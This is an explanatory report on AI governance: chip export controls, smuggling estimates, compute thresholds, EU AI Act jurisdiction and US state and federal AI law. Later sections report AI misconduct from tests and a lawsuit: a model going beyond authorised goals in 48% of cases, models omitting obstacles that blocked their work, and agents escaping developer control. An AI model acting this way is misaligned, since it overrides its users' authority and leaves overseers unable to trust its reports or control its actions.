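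The United States has most of the legal power over where chips go. Its export rules cover chips made abroad with American technology, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a Singaporean company installs in Malaysia can remain under American rules.

### Hosting without directing

In a hypothetical case, a Singaporean company owns a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, Nvidia designed its chips, and a Chinese company rents most of the capacity.

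| Party | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Refuse to sell more chips or to update their software | Take back the chips it has sold |
| Singaporean owner | Choose tenants and switch off machines | Ignore American rules without risking its supply |
| Malaysia | Tax the site, inspect it, cut off its power | Bring in more chips for its own firms without an American licence |
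| Chinese tenant | Run its own models while the contract lasts | Keep the machines if the owner ends the contract |
| United States | Require a licence for the chips and for a large Chinese tenant | Enter the building without Malaysia's consent |

Malaysia can shut these machines down but has little power to decide what they are used for. It could pass a law reserving some of the capacity for Malaysian hospitals, or even seize the building, but it might then not receive the next shipment of chips.

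Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of smuggling there unusually high. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts chips for companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Amazon can therefore import the chips into Malaysia without the American permission that a Malaysian company needs. The Bureau also warns in the rule that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under American export controls.

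Rich countries that host data centers can negotiate better terms. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Stargate UAE, a planned campus in the United Arab Emirates with a capacity of up to 5 gigawatts, roughly that of all Kenya's power stations combined. The project's backers include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The UAE has land, energy and money that these companies want, but it still depends on American chips.

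### American chips for China

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the highest-performance chips and has refused licences for China by default (C4ADS, *AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). Under guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued in May, exporters also need a licence to sell these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips are going, even to a foreign subsidiary.

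In 2026 the government made an exception for chips no more powerful than Nvidia's H200. The think tank IFP estimated that the exception could allow exports of up to a million chips, giving Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year. Applicants had to certify that the sales wouldn't reduce supply to American customers. The chips travelled through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

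Actual sales were far smaller. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported the first shipments in August. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping, after sales of $2.4 billion in the latest quarter. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 H200s. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the halt put the licensing agreement between Washington and Beijing in doubt.

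These sales therefore required both American permission and Nvidia's willingness to sell. China can also refuse to buy. After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in July 2025, China restricted imports of it.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could usually rent one in another country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to advisory opinions from 2009 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department said that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. The chip stayed where it was, and the customer received only the results of calculations.

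The November rule narrows this gap but does not declare remote use an export. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such a tenant needs a licence at that point. Officials decide on applications case by case. Data centres that already had such tenants have 90 days from 19 November, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Since the requirement applies to exporting and transferring chips, it may not cover machines that have stayed in the United States.

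"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million at one data centre or across linked ones. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832 and the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, that many chips would take nearly 13 months to do 10^25 FLOP.

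A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s in each of several unlinked data centres. This would work for running a finished model, but poorly for training one large model across them, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to check whether the rule would count them together.

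The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. Epoch AI points out that many of these now run on large transformer models, the same broad type of network that chatbots use. A data centre operator may have trouble telling whether a customer is ranking videos or training a language model without inspecting the work more closely than most customers would like.

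Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must check their customers for direct and indirect Chinese control. These checks are supposed to catch tenants that hide their ownership. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued that without similar checks, the United States couldn't enforce its existing controls or know how companies were evading them. The checks will probably work well against a subsidiary with a public parent company, but less reliably against a shell company whose owner appears only in a private agreement.

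The Commerce Department issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Companies can send comments to the Commerce Department until January 2027, though the other two bodies may make the decisions.

### Chips that report their location

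Paper records can be false, so some members of Congress want to use the chips themselves to help verify their location. The proposed Chip Security Act would allow location checks through on-site inspections, company statements or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). It is one of three chip-security bills that the Senate may add to its annual defence bill.

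In one possible design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Kuala Lumpur takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out China. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. The method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in a device in Malaysia.

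The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Measuring a delay is simple in principle, and the harder problems are probably protecting the key and deciding what happens when a chip stops responding. A chip in Malaysia would also pass the test even while a Chinese company was using it remotely.

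### Public and "sovereign" computing

Governments that can't control the chip trade can still pay for computing hardware. India has made 34,381 processors available through 14 cloud companies, and Saudi Arabia has committed to 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Syed and colleagues. Stan reports that the European Union plans €30 billion of AI "gigafactories", most of it unfunded as of August 2026.

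These programmes are small by world standards. Even if all 34,381 of India's processors were H100s, they would be less than 0.2% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies have sold since 2022. That many H100s could still do 10^25 FLOP in about nine days if they ran as a single cluster at 40% of top speed. But India's processors are divided among 14 companies and many users, so no one project gets them all.

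A public programme lets a government choose who gets time on the machines, such as universities working on a language that foreign companies neglect. It doesn't change who makes the chips or who can restrict future orders. American researchers face a milder version of this problem because they compete with companies for scarce chips. CNAS (2026) called chip production a "binding constraint" on new AI computing and asked Congress for much more money for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to compute.

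### The case for compute as a point of control

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the best-known case for regulating AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They compared compute with the other things a developer needs, mainly data, algorithms and skilled people, and argued that it has four useful properties:

1. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.
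2. It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object that a seller or government can keep from someone.
3. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and measure how fast they work.
4. A few firms make it, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few companies.

They concluded from these properties that governments can use compute to see who is developing powerful AI, direct resources towards uses they prefer, and enforce rules. They also warned that such controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and wanted governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

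The argument also depends on dangerous abilities requiring a lot of compute. If a model trained with little compute can do the same harm, a government could know the location of every large cluster and still miss that model. Sastry and colleagues recognised that better algorithms could weaken compute controls over time.

### How the four properties hold up

Smuggling is the most direct test of whether governments can keep chips from people. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI compute there. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

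Epoch used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China. First, it added up the chips in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Assuming that investigators catch about a quarter of smuggling, this gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. It is encouraging that the results are fairly close, but both rely on some of the same reports, and nobody knows the true detection rate. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed much of it on to China.

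Trade records provide separate evidence of chip smuggling into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though two countries' customs records can also differ for reasons other than smuggling.

Smuggled chips made up only about 3% of the world's AI compute, so export controls kept most chips out of China. But the controls didn't stop any particular well-funded Chinese developer from getting enough chips for a large training run. Controls on compute can slow a country down much more reliably than they can keep one laboratory from getting a given amount of compute.

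Rented compute is even harder to count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents remotely. These figures are bounds on what is possible, and its main conclusion is that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the real number. So a government can't measure how much compute is being used unless the owners of the machines, who can measure it, report it.

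The public often can't tell what hardware a model was trained on either. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no indication of which hardware was used to train at least 40% of top models. Satellite images may reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model, answering customers' queries or recommending videos. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

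The growing use of finished models makes detection even harder. Reading or generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter (a weight the model uses for that token), so a model with 400 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A Chinese tenant can rent 760 H100s without triggering the November rule. At a fifth of their top speed, those chips could run about 3,700 copies of such a model at once, each producing 50 tokens a second. The copies can run in different places, so they don't require a large cluster.

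Counting operations per second also misses improvements in memory and in the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6 times. A fixed TPP limit therefore allows more agents each year.

The fourth property has held up best. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* tracks five chip designers that together account for the large majority of AI compute. Google's rise has made Nvidia less dominant, but Google, like Nvidia, is an American company that relies on TSMC. Huawei's flagship data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

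That concentration also gives the companies power. A government that relies on Nvidia to count chips, check buyers and build in location signals needs its cooperation. Foster's account suggests that a company may express more confidence about what it can do in private than its trade association does in public. American controls also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which would eventually weaken the controls.

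### Counting FLOP

Many AI laws use training compute as a rough measure of how capable a model is. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. China's draft export controls also use 10^26 as one of their tests.

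For a language model, the main stage of training takes roughly

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 comes from the arithmetic for each parameter and token. Predicting the next token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much again. For a model with 400 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, this gives

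6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is more than seven times the EU threshold but below California's. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed would do that much computation in about three weeks.

The formula leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, which California's law counts. If the developer spent 40% as much compute again on those stages, the total would be just over 10^26. An outsider who knew the number of parameters but thought the developer might have used anywhere from 20 to 45 trillion tokens would estimate between 4.8 × 10^25 and 1.08 × 10^26. That range includes California's threshold, so regulators depend on the developer's own count.

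Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the training compute for Claude models had typically been too high. By his count, Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If that count includes every stage that California counts, those models aren't frontier models under California's law, which requires a developer to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. In that case, Anthropic could release some of the world's most capable models without a legal duty to publish a report, though it may still publish one voluntarily.

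### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Kaplan attributes most of the recent capability growth to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers who need 10^26 FLOP to reach a given level of ability today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later.

| Years later | FLOP for the same ability | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
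|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | Yes | On the line |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | No | No |

At that rate, the compute needed for an ability that first appears at California's threshold falls below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, it would take about 25 months. The exact rate is uncertain, but legislators usually take much longer than either period to amend a law.

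Compute still matters to leading developers because they can combine better algorithms with more chips. Kaplan himself calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A compute threshold may therefore still identify some of the companies with the largest training runs even after it no longer identifies every model with a given dangerous ability. This is useful if the law aims to make the biggest developers report what they are doing, but much less useful if it aims to keep a certain hacking skill from spreading.

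The European Commission can amend the Act's threshold to account for better algorithms and hardware, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year. But to keep covering models of the same ability, officials would have to cut each threshold about sixfold every year. After three years, California's would be about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which takes about 320,000 hours on an H100 running at 40% of its top speed. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs about $650,000, so the law would start to cover university projects and small companies, most of which would be building something harmless.

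The EU can designate models below the compute threshold, so it doesn't have to choose between missing dangerous models and regulating hundreds of harmless ones. But this power depends on testing individual models. A FLOP count can help the Commission decide which models to examine first.

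## Whose law applies to a deployed configuration

A compute threshold applies to a model, but a hospital or bank uses a deployed configuration, which combines the model with instructions, tools, safeguards, servers and users. These may be in several countries, each with its own laws. The configuration in use also often differs from the one tested, so a hospital can learn little about its own system even from an accurate test result.

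### The tested system and the one in use

Instructions alone can change how a model behaves. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. A company that uses the same weights through the API won't get this benefit unless it writes similar instructions.

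Safeguards can also differ between a test and ordinary use. InfoQ (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws when tested without the safeguards of the public version, which restricts advanced hacking tasks. The test is a good guide to what a thief with the weights could do, but not to what an ordinary customer can do.

OpenAI also ran a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, again without the usual safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised goals in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a fair comparison of the two models, but the 48% probably overstates how often Sol would do this when customers use it. OpenAI also claims that tasks on a computer now take about half as long, but that figure combines the new model with an updated Codex harness, so someone who runs Astra in other software may see a smaller gain.

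The same weights can produce different behaviour for different users. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI trained the model to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high-risk. An evaluator with an ordinary account would not see this adjusted behaviour.

A model's weights can also change without changing its legal identity. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that under European guidelines any further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A test of the earlier weights may therefore no longer be valid for the later ones, even though the law can treat both as one model.

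### Five facts that give a state a claim

Jurisdiction covers making rules, judging disputes and enforcing the result. States have much more freedom to make rules about events abroad than to enforce those rules there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. A German law can cover a company in Brazil, but German officials can't search its offices there unless Brazil agrees.

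States mostly base their claims over AI on five facts.

| Fact | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the developer or deployer is established | The EU AI Act covers deployers based in the EU | Companies can move or set up subsidiaries |
| Where someone offers the system | China's rules cover chatbots offered to its public | A download page reaches almost every country |
| Where people use the output | The EU AI Act covers some systems run entirely abroad | The company may not know where its output goes |
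| Where the servers are | Police can seize machines in their own country | The customer can move the work elsewhere |
| Where harm occurs | EU courts usually apply the law of the place of damage in injury cases | The claim usually comes after the harm |

The location of a server only partly determines which governments can obtain its data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a company subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever it stores the data. If an American company runs a data centre in Frankfurt, German police can seek the data there, and American courts can order the company to hand it over.

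### The reach of the EU AI Act

Under Article 2(1), the EU AI Act covers providers that put AI systems into service in the EU, or place AI systems or general-purpose models on the market there, wherever the providers are based. It also covers deployers established or located in the EU, and providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

Without the last rule, a German employer could avoid the Act by sending job applications to a company outside the EU, which would rank them with an AI system and return only the list. The Act's recitals narrow the rule to output that is *intended* for use in the EU, so a Brazilian company doesn't come under the Act just because a customer forwards a report to Berlin.

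Article 2 of the Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as most testing before a product reaches the market.

The Act places most obligations on providers. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using many high-risk systems.

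A deployer can become a provider without training anything. Article 25 makes a company or public body the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, which then remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

If a hospital instructs a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first, it has changed the chatbot's purpose and must therefore meet the provider's duties for a system whose weights it has never seen. The original provider must normally cooperate and share the necessary information, but not if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Many providers will include such a clause because it is easy to add, and a hospital that ignores it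 may be unable to get the documents it needs.

A change is "substantial" if the provider did not foresee it in its original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Connecting a triage system to a tool that cancels appointments might count, depending on what the provider had assessed, but correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would not. Deployers therefore need to know which configuration the provider assessed as well as which model it used.

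### When a modified model gets a new provider

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for models and systems, so a company that adapts someone else's model may become the provider of a system without becoming the provider of a model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set a rough test for who counts as a model provider, based on the compute used to modify the model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes a model provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute.

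The previous section's example model took 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A fine-tune of 10^23 FLOP is a fairly large project, but it uses only 1/240 of that amount. On a model with 400 billion active parameters, it would cover about 42 billion tokens of new text. To reach the threshold, the modifier would need about 10 trillion tokens, more than most hospitals or software companies could find on any medical subject.

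The result can change if the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original developer used. According to the law firm Freshfields, the modifier should then use a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| What the modifier knows about the original | Threshold | Does a 10^23 FLOP fine-tune exceed it? |
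|---|---|---|
| It took 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^25 | No |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |

The same fine-tune can therefore make a company a model provider if the original model is weaker and poorly documented. This gives companies that modify models a reason to choose well-documented ones, or at least to make a careful estimate.

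The one-third rule is an indicator of whether a modification meets a broader test. According to *General-purpose AI models*, by another law firm, CMS, a modifier becomes a provider if its change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a poor guide to systemic risk. Retraining the example model on 10 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the threshold, yet can be enough to remove its refusals. The Commission could argue that whoever did this had become the provider under the broader test. The modifier could reply that the FAQ treats the one-third figure as the test itself.

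A spokesperson defended the high one-third threshold to The Stack, saying that many European businesses only modify existing models and should not be "unduly burdened". That is a good reason to exempt a company that teaches a model legal vocabulary, but not one that removes safeguards. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged in its consultation paper on the guidelines that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, so companies can't treat the threshold as final.

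According to Orrick, a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has a model provider's duties only for its own changes. The original developer stays responsible for the original model.

### Who supervises a developer's own products

Until 2026 it was unclear who should supervise a product such as a chatbot when one company had developed both the product and its underlying model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most such products. The rule also applies when two companies in the same corporate group develop the model and the product.

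If OpenAI sells a recruitment tool built on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a French start-up builds the same tool on OpenAI's model, the AI Office supervises the model and the French authorities supervise the tool. In both cases, the French authorities supervise a French employer that uses the tool, because the AI Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group.

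National authorities still supervise some AI systems when the same company makes both the model and the system, including those related to medical devices, machinery and other products already covered by EU safety law, and those used in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The AI Office supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever developed the model.

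The arrangement lets the same officials examine both the model and the product, so they can see how one affects the other. But it also makes national authorities depend on the AI Office. If German officials suspect that an American chatbot breaks the Act, they can send the office a reasoned request, and it has up to four months to say whether it will take action. The omnibus requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, but this is subject to the normal budget process, so the office may still have too few staff.

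The omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems. According to WSGR Data Advisor, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The duties for general-purpose models are already in force, but models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

### A Chinese model in a German hospital

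A hypothetical Chinese developer publishes the weights of the 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP model. A Brazilian company fine-tunes it with 10^23 FLOP and sells it under its own name as a system for sorting emergency patients by urgency. An American cloud company hosts it in Frankfurt, and a German hospital uses it.

| Party | Role under the EU AI Act | Who supervises it | How easily they can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
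| Chinese developer | Provider of a model presumed to have systemic risk | European Commission | Hard if it has no assets in the EU |
| Brazilian company | Provider of a high-risk system | German authorities | They can keep the product off the German market |
| American cloud company | Usually none, if it only hosts | Data protection authorities | Easy, since it has premises and customers in Germany |
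| German hospital | Deployer | German authorities | Easy |

PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk or models whose developers charge for commercial use. The Chinese developer would therefore have to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and appoint a representative in the EU. If it ignored these duties, the Commission could fine it but might never collect the money.

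The developer could instead exclude the EU in its licence, as Tencent has done for some of its Hunyuan models. PPC Land reports that the upstream developer is responsible for the model unless it explicitly excludes the EU market. If it does, a company that builds the model into a product for that market counts as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines. The Brazilian company would then take on duties for a model it didn't train, with little access to the records it would need, so a cautious company would choose another model.

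The Brazilian company's duties apply to a finished medical product. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* includes among its examples of high-risk systems those that assess whether someone can receive a certain treatment, and the Act lists emergency triage separately. The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Triage software would probably also count as a medical device, in which case the duties start in August 2028. Medical device law and the EU's data protection law already limit what the hospital can use.

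The delay could also become permanent for some products. Under the omnibus, if the company sells the first copy before the duties start, later copies of the same type can stay exempt unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. An AI product that gets new weights every few months may lose this exemption quickly, which gives its supplier a reason to keep an old model in use.

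Brazil, China and the United States have narrower claims. Brazil's data protection law covers the fine-tuning if the company processes patients' records in Brazil. China has little control over weights that are already public, and its draft export controls exempt them. The United States can require the cloud company to hand over data the company controls, and could use sanctions or export law to make it stop serving the hospital.

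Changing one fact at a time shows which facts matter most.

| Change | Who gains a claim | Who loses one | Who could enforce most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital is in São Paulo | Brazil, over the hospital | Germany, over the hospital; the EU, over the triage system | Brazil |
| The servers are in Virginia | The United States, over the machines | Germany, over the machines | Germany, through the hospital |
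| A German company with no American business hosts the system | Nobody | The United States, over the host | Germany |
| The company runs the system in Brazil and sends back results | Brazil, over the machines | Germany, over the machines | Germany, through the hospital |
| The hospital fine-tunes the model and builds the system itself | Germany, over the hospital as provider | Brazil, over the fine-tuning | Germany |
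| The Chinese developer sells the finished triage system | The AI Office, but only if it isn't a medical device | Brazil, over the supplier | Germany, through the hospital |
| The fine-tune takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP | The Commission, over the Brazilian company as model provider | Nobody | The Commission, if the company has assets in the EU |

If a German hospital moves the servers running its AI system to Virginia, little changes under the EU AI Act, because the hospital and its patients are still in Germany. The hospital would need a legal basis for sending patients' data to the United States. German officials could no longer seize the servers, but they could still order the hospital to stop using them.

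Moving the hospital to São Paulo matters more, because nobody would then use the output in the EU, and the Brazilian company would not have sold the triage system there. The EU would still have a claim to regulate the published model, and the host in Frankfurt would still have duties under European data protection law, even for Brazilian patients' data.

In most versions, the German authorities can act most easily against the hospital, although the hospital knows least about the model. They can stop a dangerous use quickly this way, but they can't make anyone repair the weights. If the fault is in the model, either the developer has to fix it or the Brazilian company has to work around it or switch models. A hospital could protect itself with a contract that requires the company to name the model version, give notice of changes and pay for a replacement if regulators object.

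### State laws and the federal government

American states can make similar claims over one another's companies. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from pigs raised in other states. The decision suggests that a state can set conditions for AI sold to its residents even if the developer is elsewhere, as long as the state doesn't favour local companies.

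California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

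New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A developer in San Francisco with customers in Manhattan would therefore have to comply with both laws. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety bill.

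A company can meet both states' deadlines by reporting every incident to both within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The duties therefore add up but don't conflict. Supporters of a single federal law complain of a "patchwork" of state rules, a complaint that would be stronger if one state required what another prohibited, or if fifty states each required a different report. With two or three similar laws, the extra cost is probably small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

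Only a valid federal law or the Constitution can override a state law. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, therefore told officials to look for grounds to challenge state AI laws and created a Justice Department task force for this purpose. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the Commerce Department missed its 11 March 2026 deadline to list "onerous" state laws.

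The first target was Colorado, the only state whose AI law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado wanted developers and deployers to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", even if unintentional. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined on 24 April, arguing that the law violates equal protection because it makes companies correct for race and sex while allowing some discrimination that promotes diversity. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports that a federal court paused enforcement, and that a compromise bill dropped the compulsory bias audits and moved the start date to January 2027.

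The administration put pressure on Colorado, but this argument would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which deal with catastrophic risks. To remove those laws, the federal government would need a different constitutional argument or an act of Congress.

Congress has several proposals, including a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. The draft would block some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, while leaving states free to regulate how people use and deploy AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's main federal duties as transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent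 verification.

They introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July, and it went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would cover developers that invest heavily in AI research, which avoids relying on a compute threshold that becomes less effective as algorithms improve. A summary by PRIA, a service that analyses legislation, says states could no longer add duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or reports of catastrophic incidents. They could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate deployers and users, and decide what their own agencies buy.

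Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators on a Senate draft wanted to override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. States would lose more power under this draft than under the FRONTIER Act, but their residents would get more federal protection.

In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general asked Congress not to override state AI laws, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's office, 2025). Their best argument is that if a federal law removed state rules before a federal agency was ready to replace them, nobody would be in charge.

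### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports two legal bases for the suit, both much older than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares.

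The fraud allegations concern OpenAI's public statements. According to Xinhua's summary, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public about only 27 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, but admitted more than 80 to investigators. If that is accurate, the difference is the most damaging fact in the case. OpenAI could answer that the two counts used different definitions, or that it never claimed the public list was complete.

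Public nuisance may be harder to prove, because the state has to show a wider danger to the public. Hugging Face said the attackers reached five customer datasets, and that it found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, argues that people should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from OpenAI's experiments. California courts have accepted a broad view of nuisance before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld an order that made three companies pay towards removing lead paint from homes, because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous.

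OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has added since July. This response may persuade a judge that some court orders are unnecessary, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled the public, since a developer ought to describe accurately a risk that every developer knows about.

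The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with profits from the alleged practices and an order to change them. The total penalties depend on what counts as a violation. Together, the two defendants could owe up to about $265,000 if the court counted only the 53 or so undisclosed incidents, or up to $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

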